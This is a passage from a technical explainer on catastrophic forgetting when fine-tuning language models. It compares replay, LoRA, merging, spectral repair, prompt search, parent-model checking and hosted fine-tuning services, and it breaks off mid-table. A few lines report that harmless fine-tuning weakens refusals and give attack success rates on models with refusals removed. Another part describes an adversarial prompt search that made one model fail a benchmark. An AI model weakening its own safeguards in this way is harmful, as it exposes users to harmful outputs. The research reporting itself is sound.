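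A large gap in the Verilog experiment is that all three tests of forgetting were multiple-choice, the kind on which Joshi and colleagues measured the smallest losses. Text that resembles web pages may protect knowledge without protecting refusals, formatting or conversation. To help protect these, the firm could also have the parent model answer a few thousand varied questions, some in Spanish, and apply the KL penalty to those answers.

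Replay can also save time. In the small models that Marek and colleagues used for most of their work, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Beyond that point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting any further. With replay, they could train at a high rate and finish much sooner, with little forgetting.

### The limit set by capacity

Replay cannot help a model that has no room for new information. A language model can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights can store at most 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of text, about 17,000 per weight, and compared it with one trained on only 20 per weight. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, using the KL penalty to protect their English.

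The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could not do both. In a wider set of runs, a strong penalty preserved the heavily trained models' English but kept them from reaching the target in Spanish, while a weak penalty let them reach it but made their English much worse. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

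This is another reason for catastrophic overtraining, besides the sharp valleys described earlier. The limit probably doesn't affect the law firm, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight and a few thousand contract comments contain little new information. But developers have trained some very small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, and if a firm fine-tunes one of these to run on a laptop, every new fact may displace an old one. Nobody has found the limit for models of practical size.

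### Whether LoRA forgets less

Results differ on whether LoRA protects old abilities, as many people expect it to because it trains so few numbers. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reported that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-weight model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

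The MedCalc experiments contain both outcomes. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Learning rate | Full fine-tuning: MedCalc | General score | LoRA: MedCalc | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 54.8 | 78.4 | 19.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.000005 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 23.7 | 75.7 |

At the lower rate, LoRA was worse on both counts. At the higher rate, it learned much less and kept much more. Yet the LoRA model hardly differed between the two rows. What changed was the full fine-tuning run that Lin and colleagues compared it with. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same reversal. (Gemma's general score under LoRA was 12.4% at both rates, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than forgetting.)

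The learning rate probably accounts for much of the disagreement. LoRA usually needs a rate around ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Marek and colleagues used one small rate, 0.00001, for every method. That explains why LoRA learned little in their test, but it doesn't fully explain the extra forgetting, which has at least two possible causes. First, they measured forgetting by how well the model predicted its pretraining text, which can get worse without any change in benchmark scores. Second, LoRA's rank restricts a weight change to a few directions without limiting its size, whereas full fine-tuning can spread the change over many. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) cites work by Shuttleworth and colleagues showing that LoRA adds strong directions at nearly right angles to those the parent model's matrices already use, and that these "intruder" directions cause forgetting.

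Thede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on legal data with different LoRA settings. Raising either the rank or the learning rate improved legal performance but also increased forgetting. This suggests that LoRA often causes less forgetting than a badly tuned full fine-tuning run because it changes the model less. The useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. A firm that picks LoRA to save memory should still search for a good learning rate and test the model's old abilities.

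### Merging with the parent

A firm that has already fine-tuned a model can still undo part of the change by merging the model with its parent. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of each weight's values before and after fine-tuning, which worked well after RLHF. In the earlier example with two weights, an equal average gives the halfway point, which kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the damage.

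Averaging worked less well in real models. After training at the higher learning rate, it raised the MedCalc models' general score from 38.1 to 64.4 but lowered their MedCalc score from 55.8 to 40.1. Training at the lower rate instead gave a general score of 69.2 and a MedCalc score of 53.4, both higher than after averaging.

More elaborate merging methods keep only some of the changes from fine-tuning. TIES keeps the largest changes, while DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Thede and colleagues tested both, along with plain averaging, on a Llama model after SFT on legal data. With every method, giving more weight to the fine-tuned model improved legal performance and increased forgetting. Merging and LoRA thus let a trainer choose a balance between stability and plasticity, but neither achieved both in full. Applying DPO after the merge recovered some of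 the legal performance but did not remove the trade-off.

These results seem to conflict with the claim that gentler training sacrifices little on the new task, but both can be true if gains on that task level off before losses elsewhere do. Near the top of the learning curve, a trainer can give up a point or two on the new task and avoid a lot of damage. Lower on the curve, preserving each point of existing ability means giving up more of the new task's gains, as it did for SFT on the bar exam. Thede and colleagues also compared merging with SFT runs that all used one configuration, so they did not test whether better-tuned SFT would have avoided the trade-off.

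The gains from fine-tuning in their experiments were often small. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, SFT raised the score of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model by 1.2% and that of the 12-billion-weight Gemma by 1.5%, relative to their parent models. SFT raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 9.6%, but DPO raised it by 15.4%, and DPO generally caused much less forgetting. Changing the training method can sometimes improve task performance and reduce forgetting at the same time, which no amount of merging did.

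### Repair after training

Merging shrinks every change by the same proportion, useful or not. Abro and Tahir tried to separate the useful changes from the rest. Each training step uses a small batch, whose gradient differs somewhat from that of the whole dataset, and they argue that these random differences accumulate in the weights because nothing in the loss removes them. On their account, the new skill lies in a few strong patterns, and much of the damage comes from this accumulated noise.

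For each weight matrix, one method subtracts the parent's version from the fine-tuned one and applies singular value decomposition, which rewrites the difference as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. It then discards the patterns whose strength falls below a cut-off. Random matrix theory gives this cut-off, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 9, 4, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median would be 1 and only the first two patterns would remain. The method adds the remaining patterns to the parent's weights. It needs both checkpoints but no data or further training, and takes minutes on one graphics processor.

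Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks each, then tested the 14 models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three points, 30 fell by at least three and 41 changed by less. However, 13 of the 14 models collapsed on at least one benchmark.

A good repair should reverse the losses and keep the improvements. For each method, the table shows the average share of each loss it reversed, the share of each improvement it kept, and its score on the new task as a percentage of the fine-tuned model's. LoRA is an alternative way to train, so its first figure is the share of the losses it avoided.

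| Method | Losses reversed | Improvements elsewhere kept | New-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weak patterns | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Averaging with the parent | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

Removing weak patterns did best overall, but plain averaging came close on the losses and was about as good overall on the Llama model. The repair also lowered six of the 41 scores that fine-tuning had left alone to at least three points below the parent's. But it restored some of the safety behaviour that harmless fine-tuning had weakened, without using safety data.

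*HyperRepair*, which adds a small corrective network, brought models back to 93.4% of their base models' average general score. That figure is not comparable with the 80.9%. If fine-tuning lowers a model's score from 80 to 60 and a repair raises it to 74.7, the model has 93.4% of its original score but has regained only about 74% of what it lost.

High recovery figures don't show that the fine-tuned model still had the abilities in a hidden form. Any method that moves weights back towards the parent will restore old abilities, because the parent's checkpoint contains them, and *HyperRepair*'s network also learned from its own general examples. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) provides better evidence for hidden abilities. It reports that, in small controlled settings, a little retraining on pretraining data quickly revived abilities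 that seemed lost. The spectral repair does show that much of the damage was unnecessary, since the models kept 97.3% of their new-task score after the repair.

It is less clear where in the weights the damage lies. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest pattern in each matrix, whereas Abro and Tahir kept the strongest patterns and removed the rest. The first group had taught a model new facts and the second had taught models tasks such as answering medical questions, so the location may depend on what the model has learned. The firm would have to try a repair on its own model and rerun the same tests, so it needs to have kept the parent checkpoint.

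## Adapting a frozen model without training it

A firm that never changes a model's weights doesn't have to repair lost abilities, but it still has to adapt a general chat model to review contracts. It can do that only through the model's input.

### What a prompt can supply

The simplest addition is a set of instructions, such as a limit of fifteen words per comment. Examples help when the firm can't easily describe what it wants. Five clauses with the lawyers' own comments will probably show the right level of bluntness better than any adjective.

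Retrieval gives a model facts from documents. A search program looks through a collection for passages related to the request and adds the best matches to the prompt. The firm could supply a tenancy statute passed last week this way, without the risk that Kaplan and colleagues found in fine-tuning, where new facts interfered with similar old ones. But if the search misses the relevant section, the model can rely only on its weights. The model can also use tools, which are programs such as a calculator for a payment schedule. It calls a tool by writing a request in a set format, and other software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.

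| Addition | What it can supply | What the model must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Format, tone, the steps of a procedure | Carry out each step |
| Examples | Style and simple patterns | Apply them to cases that look different |
| Retrieved documents | Facts, including new or confidential ones | Understand and use them |
| Tools | Exact calculation, current data | Recognise when to call which tool |

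None of these gives the model a skill directly. *From Context to Skills* (2026) distinguishes between picking up a simple pattern from examples, which models have done for years, and a harder ability it calls context learning. Context learning means reasoning with knowledge that is in the prompt but was not in the pretraining data. In one method the paper tests, a model reads a document and writes a set of skills, which then go at the start of the prompt.

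### The original case for frozen models

In 2021, written prompts were a poor substitute for training. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with examples in its prompt, while a fine-tuned T5 model with a sixteenth as many weights scored 89.3. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tried to close the gap by learning the prompt. Before a model processes a token, it replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers. A written prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens. Prompt tuning puts a few extra lists in front of the input and adjusts their numbers by gradient descent to raise

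P(right answer | learned prompt, input)

while the model's own weights stay fixed. For the largest T5, a learned prompt of five tokens holds 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in a fine-tuned copy. At that size, prompt tuning (with longer prompts of 100 tokens) matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE. In smaller models it lagged behind.

Lester and colleagues argued that a single unchanged model could then serve many tasks, even within one batch of requests, because each request includes its own prompt. They also found that prompt tuning sometimes worked better than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, the two methods did equally well on more questions of that kind, but on questions about textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and fine-tuning 54.3. That was by far the largest difference among six new kinds of material,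 and fine-tuning did slightly better on two of the six.

Learned and written prompts suit different users. Learning a prompt requires gradients, which someone who can only send text to a closed model can't compute. A learned prompt is also unreadable. Lester and colleagues looked up the real words closest to each learned token and found clusters such as "technology" and "technologies", but the sequence as a whole made little sense. A lawyer can correct an outdated rule in a written prompt, whereas a learned prompt needs retraining. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) adds that learned prompts slow the model down and rival full fine-tuning only in models with about 10 billion weights.

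In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (2022), Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues at the company AI21 Labs argued that a frozen model can't forget, so a developer can give it a new ability without disturbing the others. Someone who adds a task to a model already fine-tuned on fifty may have to retrain it on all fifty-one. The researchers thought earlier attachments to frozen models had been too small, so they built larger ones.

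In one experiment, a small trained network read each input and produced a learned prompt to suit it. With this network attached, a frozen model with 7 billion weights averaged 61.9 on a large collection of language tasks, compared with 61.6 for T0++, an 11-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the same collection. The frozen model was better at judging sentiment (91.9 against 84.6) and worse at summarising (35.9 against 40.0). The two started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, but it shows that a frozen model could compete with a fine-tuned one.

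In a second experiment, a search retrieved 100 passages per question, but only about 17 fitted into the model's input. Using a small ranking model to choose which passages to include raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 48.7%. With a better search and 17 billion weights, the frozen model reached 53.7%, level with a prominent fine-tuned system whose model had fewer than a billion weights. A third experiment used no documents. Passing each question through the same frozen model twice raised accuracy from 21.6% to 26.0%. A user could therefore use more computation on each question instead of training the model further.

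### Automatic search for written prompts

All of these methods trained something outside the model. Chat models have since become much better at following written instructions, and software can now search for good ones. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, described a method that works roughly like this:

1. Run the current prompt on a few training examples and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the grader.
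2. Give the record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on the same examples and discard it if it does no better.
4. Otherwise, score it on a larger set and add it to a pool.
5. Pick a prompt from the pool and start again.

When choosing which prompt to revise, GEPA keeps those that do best on at least one example and favours those that do best on many. If one version of the law firm's prompt handles indemnities best and another handles payment terms best, both stay in the pool. Always revising the prompt with the best average score tends to leave the search stuck on one strategy. On four tasks, that approach produced an average gain of 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

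In one task, a model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first search's results. The original prompt was a single line. The evolved prompt was about a page long and included advice such as searching for the wider region when the question is about that region but the summary gives the population of a small parish. The model could already write such a query, but it needed instructions on when to do so.

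Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reward training on Qwen3 8B. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Original prompt and weights | Reward training | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
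| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Prompt search scored higher than reward training on five of the six tasks and used far fewer attempts, between 1,839 and 7,051 per task compared with 24,000. Its largest leads were on tasks where a written strategy for finding documents helps a lot. It scored lower on AIME, where the difficulty was probably in carrying out a solution rather than choosing what to attempt. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap is about two problems. The reward training may also have been too short. It raised the HotpotQA score by one point, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other studies use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

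GEPA also works on closed models, since it needs only text. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B and used unchanged raised it to 62.0, so a firm that switches models may be able to keep most of its work. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between improving a prompt and training the weights. On a hard version of HoVer, this reached 22.9%, against 18.7% for improving the prompt once and then training. But prompts don't always transfer well. When the researchers gave a model trained this way a prompt optimised for its base model, accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. A firm that fine-tunes should therefore expect to revise its prompt as well.

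More recent work trains a second model to write prompts for the frozen one. In *RLPE* (2026), the second model reads records of the frozen model's attempts and writes a prompt that then works without the second model. However, according to *TextResNet* (2026), prompt search can't recover information missing from the available evidence or make up for a model's limited capacity. In its experiments, early revisions changed the prompt substantially, but those in the last quarter of the search mainly adjusted formatting and borderline cases.

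### Learning from a prompt compared with learning from training

GEPA's prompts mostly teach strategy. By contrast, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied new facts in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, for example naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". To test the model, the researchers gave it the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

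A model fine-tuned on "Ms Ortega is responsible for the Dalton lease" might be unable to tell a client who is responsible for the Dalton lease. This is probably because fine-tuning on a sentence that starts with the name raises the probability of the description given the name, but nothing in the training loss raises the probability of the name given the description. The model would very likely answer correctly if the sentence were in its prompt.

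The prompt's advantage was only moderate on a set of articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, and it nearly vanished for categories about which the articles gave a single fact. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the model much worse at learning from its prompt. Adding more documents to the prompt confused the model, so for the largest datasets the researchers included only one document in eight. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, learned some kinds of inference better from fine-tuning than from the prompt.

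For procedures, the better method depended on the number of examples. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with an invented operation on formulas that resembles differentiation. With few examples, putting them in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more to the prompt hardly helped, while the results from fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. If the law firm has six examples of an unusual way to calculate a penalty, it should probably put them in the prompt, but if it has several thousand, training becomes more attractive.

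The two methods can also be combined. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in its prompt and write rephrasings and logical consequences of them, then added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as a model with all the documents in its prompt, and it did better in many other tests. It no longer needed the documents in its prompt, but its weights had changed, which brings back the risk of forgetting.

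### Letting the parent check a fine-tuned model's answer

If a firm already has a fine-tuned model, the frozen parent can make up for much of what that model has forgotten. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, published in October 2026, describes a method that sends every request through both models. The fine-tuned model answers first. The parent then receives the request, that answer and an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a rule in the request. The parent writes the final response. The method requires no further training, only passing text between the models.

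The researchers tested it on 11 benchmarks with 19 pairs of models. Eight of the fine-tuned models specialised in mathematics and eight in coding. The other three, which the researchers trained themselves, estimated the nutritional content of meals. Some losses of general ability were far larger than the 33.2-point average mentioned earlier. The nutrition models' prompt included instructions to reply in the language of the meal description and to point out input that had nothing to do with food, but a fine-tuned model would estimate carbohydrates when given "Hello, world!". Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of non-food requests before fine-tuning and 10.7% after training on 40,000 English meal descriptions.

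These are averages for each group of models, in per cent except for the nutrition error:

| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Coding problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Error in nutrition estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Mathematics answers that follow formatting rules | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
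| Questions within a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition answers in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising non-food requests | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

To summarise the results, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the two models the method closed:

recovery = (combined score − worse score) / (better score − worse score)

For AIME this is (53.8 − 11.3) / (56.0 − 11.3) ≈ 95%. On average, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses.

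The combination can also succeed where both models fail. One mathematics problem required an answer entirely in lower case. The parent used only lower case but made an arithmetic mistake, while the fine-tuned model got the right result but wrote a capital R. Together, they produced a correct answer in lower case. On such problems, the method satisfied both requirements 30.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% for a perfect router, which would always pick the better of the two models' answers.

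Having a model check its own answers is not enough. When the parent checked its own nutrition estimates, the error stayed at 36.6, and when the fine-tuned models checked theirs, they still recognised only 17.9% of non-food requests. The researchers' explanation resembles that of Kotha and colleagues, in which a model infers what task it faces. Suppose the parent gives the right interpretation of a request a probability of 0.2, and reading the fine-tuned model's answer raises this to 0.95. The upper limit on the KL divergence between ideal answers and the parent's then falls from −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6 to −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

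This assumes that the parent answers perfectly once it has understood the task. The parent solves 11% of AIME problems, so the assumption probably fails in mathematics, where the parent may be copying a finished solution and tidying the format. It wrote about 700 tokens per AIME problem, after the fine-tuned model had written nearly 14,000.

The model that writes the final response does not have to be the parent. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model, had a nutrition error of 17.44 on its own, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had an error of 16.46. When Gemini received the small model's answers, its error fell to 14.08. The law firm could therefore fine-tune a small open model on its archive and pass that model's comments to a stronger model that the firm cannot train.

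Running two models takes more computation than running one. For mathematics and coding, the second model wrote at most 13% as many tokens as the first. For English meal descriptions it wrote almost twice as many, 823 tokens to the first model's 415. These figures leave out the tokens that the second model has to read. The user also has to wait for both models.

The method worked less well with small parents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often returned a bare result and ignored the formatting rules, while 32-billion-weight parents rarely did. The method also failed to restore most refusals. The researchers took seven models whose refusals had been deliberately removed and used their answers as the first step. Attacks with harmful requests succeeded 17.4% of the time on the original models, 71.1% on the altered ones and 62.3% on the combination. The instruction to keep a working answer didn't cover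 safety, and a better one might help. With the current instruction, a firm whose fine-tuned model has become too compliant can't rely on the parent to catch harmful answers.

Gentler training might also have left less to recover. The nutrition models were trained for ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, twice the higher of the two rates that Lin and colleagues compared. After reward training, 11 models followed instructions about as well as the models they were trained from, with an average change of −0.2 points, so there was little for the method to recover.

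### Where frozen models fall short

Everything a firm adds to a prompt takes up space and costs money on every request. If the law firm's ten pages of house rules come to 5,000 tokens and a typical clause to 200, the rules are 25 times as long as the clause. At 1,000 clauses a day, the firm would send 5 million tokens of repeated rules. Fine-tuning could instead put the rules into the weights once. A shorter prompt also helps, and GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than those from a rival method that includes worked examples. The full archive of contracts would be far too long for a prompt, so the firm would depend on its search program to pick the right ones.

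An instruction makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all 20 in only 67% of its answers. Better wording may not help much. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score for following precise instructions by less than two points, and a variant that merged prompts lowered it by almost nine. Where a rule must always hold, the firm needs something outside the model, such as a filter on its output.

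Irrelevant text can also do harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran their search in reverse, looking for a prompt that kept the task and all the necessary instructions but made GPT-5 Mini fail. The prompt they found contained trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the final-answer placeholder instead of filling it in. Ordinary clutter is unlikely to do this much damage, because the search selected this trivia for its effect. Still, a firm that adds a paragraph to a long prompt should rerun its tests.

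Adapting a frozen model is most limited when a task needs skills that pretraining never covered. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a business-software company whose proprietary Type System does not appear in public training data. On the company's internal coding test, models with retrieval alone passed 11% of the time. Adding agents and tools brought leading models to around 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes. The figures come from C3 AI, which published them to explain why it fine-tunes its own models.

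Lorica concludes that the information was available to the models but that they had not really learned how the system worked. That is plausible, but the jump from 11% to 60% also shows that a company that tested only retrieval would have badly underestimated what it could get from frozen weights. The law firm starts from a better position, because contracts and commentary on them are common in public text. Its house rules are new to the model, but following them mostly requires reading and drafting skills that a good chat model already has.

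## Who can customise a model, for how long and at what cost

The law firm can choose between prompting and training only if its supplier offers both. The closed model that is best at contract review may not be available for training. If the firm trains a model on someone else's servers, it can lose the trained version when the supplier retires the parent model.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the user can change | What the user can inspect | What the user can keep | What the user can reverse |
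|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Instructions, examples, documents, tools | Answers, sometimes token probabilities | Prompts and test questions | Any edit to the prompt, but not the host's retirement of the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training examples and a few settings | Training and validation scores, sometimes a checkpoint from each pass | The training data, but not the weights | The fine-tuning, while the host still offers the parent |
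| Hosted training from intermediate checkpoints | Also the stage at which training starts and the mixture of data | Also how the model behaves at each stage | The data and the recipe, but usually not the weights | Any stage whose checkpoint the host still offers |
| Downloadable weights | Every weight, by any method | Weights and internal activations | A complete copy | Any change, from a saved copy |
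| The maker | Also the pretraining data and the network's design | Also the full training history | Everything | Any stage, by retraining from a saved checkpoint |

Many methods for limiting forgetting require more access than hosted fine-tuning normally gives. Merging requires the weights of both the parent and the fine-tuned model, replay with a KL penalty requires the parent's probabilities during training, and a safety monitor like the one Cao and colleagues suggest requires the model's activations. But customers of a hosted service can sometimes set the learning rate and batch size, the two controls that made most of the difference in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

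### The rise and closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* suggested training the model to always answer in German, return data in a fixed format or keep to a brand's tone. Early testers had trained instructions into the model, which let them shorten their prompts by up to 90%. Three passes through a training file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. OpenAI screened the training data for unsafe material, but Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data could weaken the model's refusals.

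By April 2024, customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). One customer, the job site Indeed, had cut the tokens in its prompts by 80%, which helped it increase its monthly messages to job seekers from under one million to about 20 million. OpenAI now saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data, so customers could return to an earlier one if the last had overfitted. The company predicted that "the vast majority of organizations will develop customized models".

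Customers with larger projects could work with OpenAI's researchers. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had tried prompts, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning, but the model's coverage of case law was still inadequate. OpenAI then changed every stage of training to add the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. Lawyers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. OpenAI gave no scores for abilities outside the law, so the announcement doesn't show whether the training weakened any of them.

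In August 2024, OpenAI extended its self-serve fine-tuning to GPT-4o, a stronger model, at $25 per million training tokens (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o*, 2024). If the law firm had 3,000 annotated clauses of 500 tokens each, three training passes would have cost $112.50. OpenAI promised to keep investing in customisation and told customers that their fine-tuned models would remain "entirely under your control".

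Less than two years later, on May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the service in stages. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access at once. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from an email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

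This is plausible, because in 2023 OpenAI had advertised fine-tuning mainly for instructions, formats and tone. But demand may also have fallen because customers could train only older models. One customer pointed out in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that SFT was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. A customer who wanted GPT-5.5 would then have had to rely on prompts, even if training would have worked better.

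The same customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired that model. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a fine-tuned model to create characters wrote that a prompt and retrieval were not enough for a consistent personality. Neither customer posted test results, but the second needed a default style that holds across many conversations, and fine-tuning changes that sort of behaviour easily.

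Laurie Voss, who works at the software company Arize, told developers that the closure exposed an existing split. Sawers reports that Voss thinks a small group of companies is training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around models they don't train.

### When hosted models stop working

A fine-tuned model on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI shuts down the model it was made from. OpenAI's retirement notices confused some customers because OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" as soon as it announces the retirement, even though the model works until its shutdown date.

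OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It may also give less notice if there are safety or compliance concerns. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on January 14, 2027, along with every model fine-tuned from them. That is three months' notice, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no reason. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before OpenAI stops accepting new jobs on January 6 will be able to use the result for little more than a week.

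Frozen snapshots stop on the same schedule. The dates in their names show roughly how long each one has been available:

| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | April 1, 2027 | 12 months |

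Other companies retire models too. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists the retirement of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and a doubling of the price of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hosted model can therefore become less attractive without changing.

When a model is retired, a customer who fine-tuned it loses more than one who only wrote a prompt. A prompt can often move to the next model, as GEPA's did, but fine-tuned weights cannot, so the customer has to train again from the original examples, if anyone still offers a suitable model to train. Digital Matters notes that OpenAI has no base model left for retraining the models that stop in January. OpenAI's suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token than any of the four models, but by default it reasons before answering, which can make responses slower and more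 expensive.

Even prompts and tests can disappear if a customer stores them only with the host. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and for its Evals platform, where customers ran tests on their models. The law firm should keep its house rules, training examples and test questions in its own files.

A different host may keep the same model running for longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, gives March 31, 2027 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of those two models. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft promised a year of use after training ends. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Both options give customers more time to migrate, but the host still decides how long the model stays available.

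### Hosted training that gives more control

Other companies continued to offer hosted fine-tuning of closed models after OpenAI's withdrawal. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could train Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Before paying for either, the firm would need to check which versions it could train and when the provider will retire them. If the firm can train only an old version, that version may be a worse starting point than the newest one, which the firm could prompt instead.

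Amazon's Nova Forge, launched in December 2025 at $100,000 a year, gives customers checkpoints from different stages in the training of Amazon's Nova models. Customers can mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected, which makes replay easier, and Amazon runs the training. They can also start from an early checkpoint, before the falling learning rate has made the model more fragile. However, an early checkpoint lacks some of the later training, so the customer may have to teach it to follow instructions. According to Lorica, Reddit used Nova Forge to build a moderation model. Reddit reports that this model misses fewer threats and has replaced several separate models.

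With Tinker, which the company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, the user writes the training program, including the loss, and the company runs each step on its own processors. A firm could therefore add a KL penalty or train on the model's own answers without owning any processors. Tinker trains LoRA corrections for open-weight models. The firm can download both the corrections and the parent model, so it could keep using the customised model elsewhere if Tinker closed.

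### Companies that train downloaded models

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, has gone much further. It began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. Lorica, who interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, reports that the models got better at the target tasks and worse at others. The company then built its own model, Thomson, by further training an open-weight model.

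In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a finished chat model that can reason at length, and updating all of its weights. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London first changed the model's political and ethical behaviour, producing a version called Snowdon. The company then continued pretraining on about 200 billion tokens, which Lorica says included legal, regulatory and news material. Two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed, then reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate citations, among other things.

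Throughout this process, the researchers tested for forgetting with CapTrack, two of whose developers also worked on Thomson. They used only 10% to 15% of the test examples during development, so that they could afford to test many checkpoints. They reported final results on a partly different set of benchmarks, which makes it less likely that they had merely tuned the model to its tests. These are some of the final scores:

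| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
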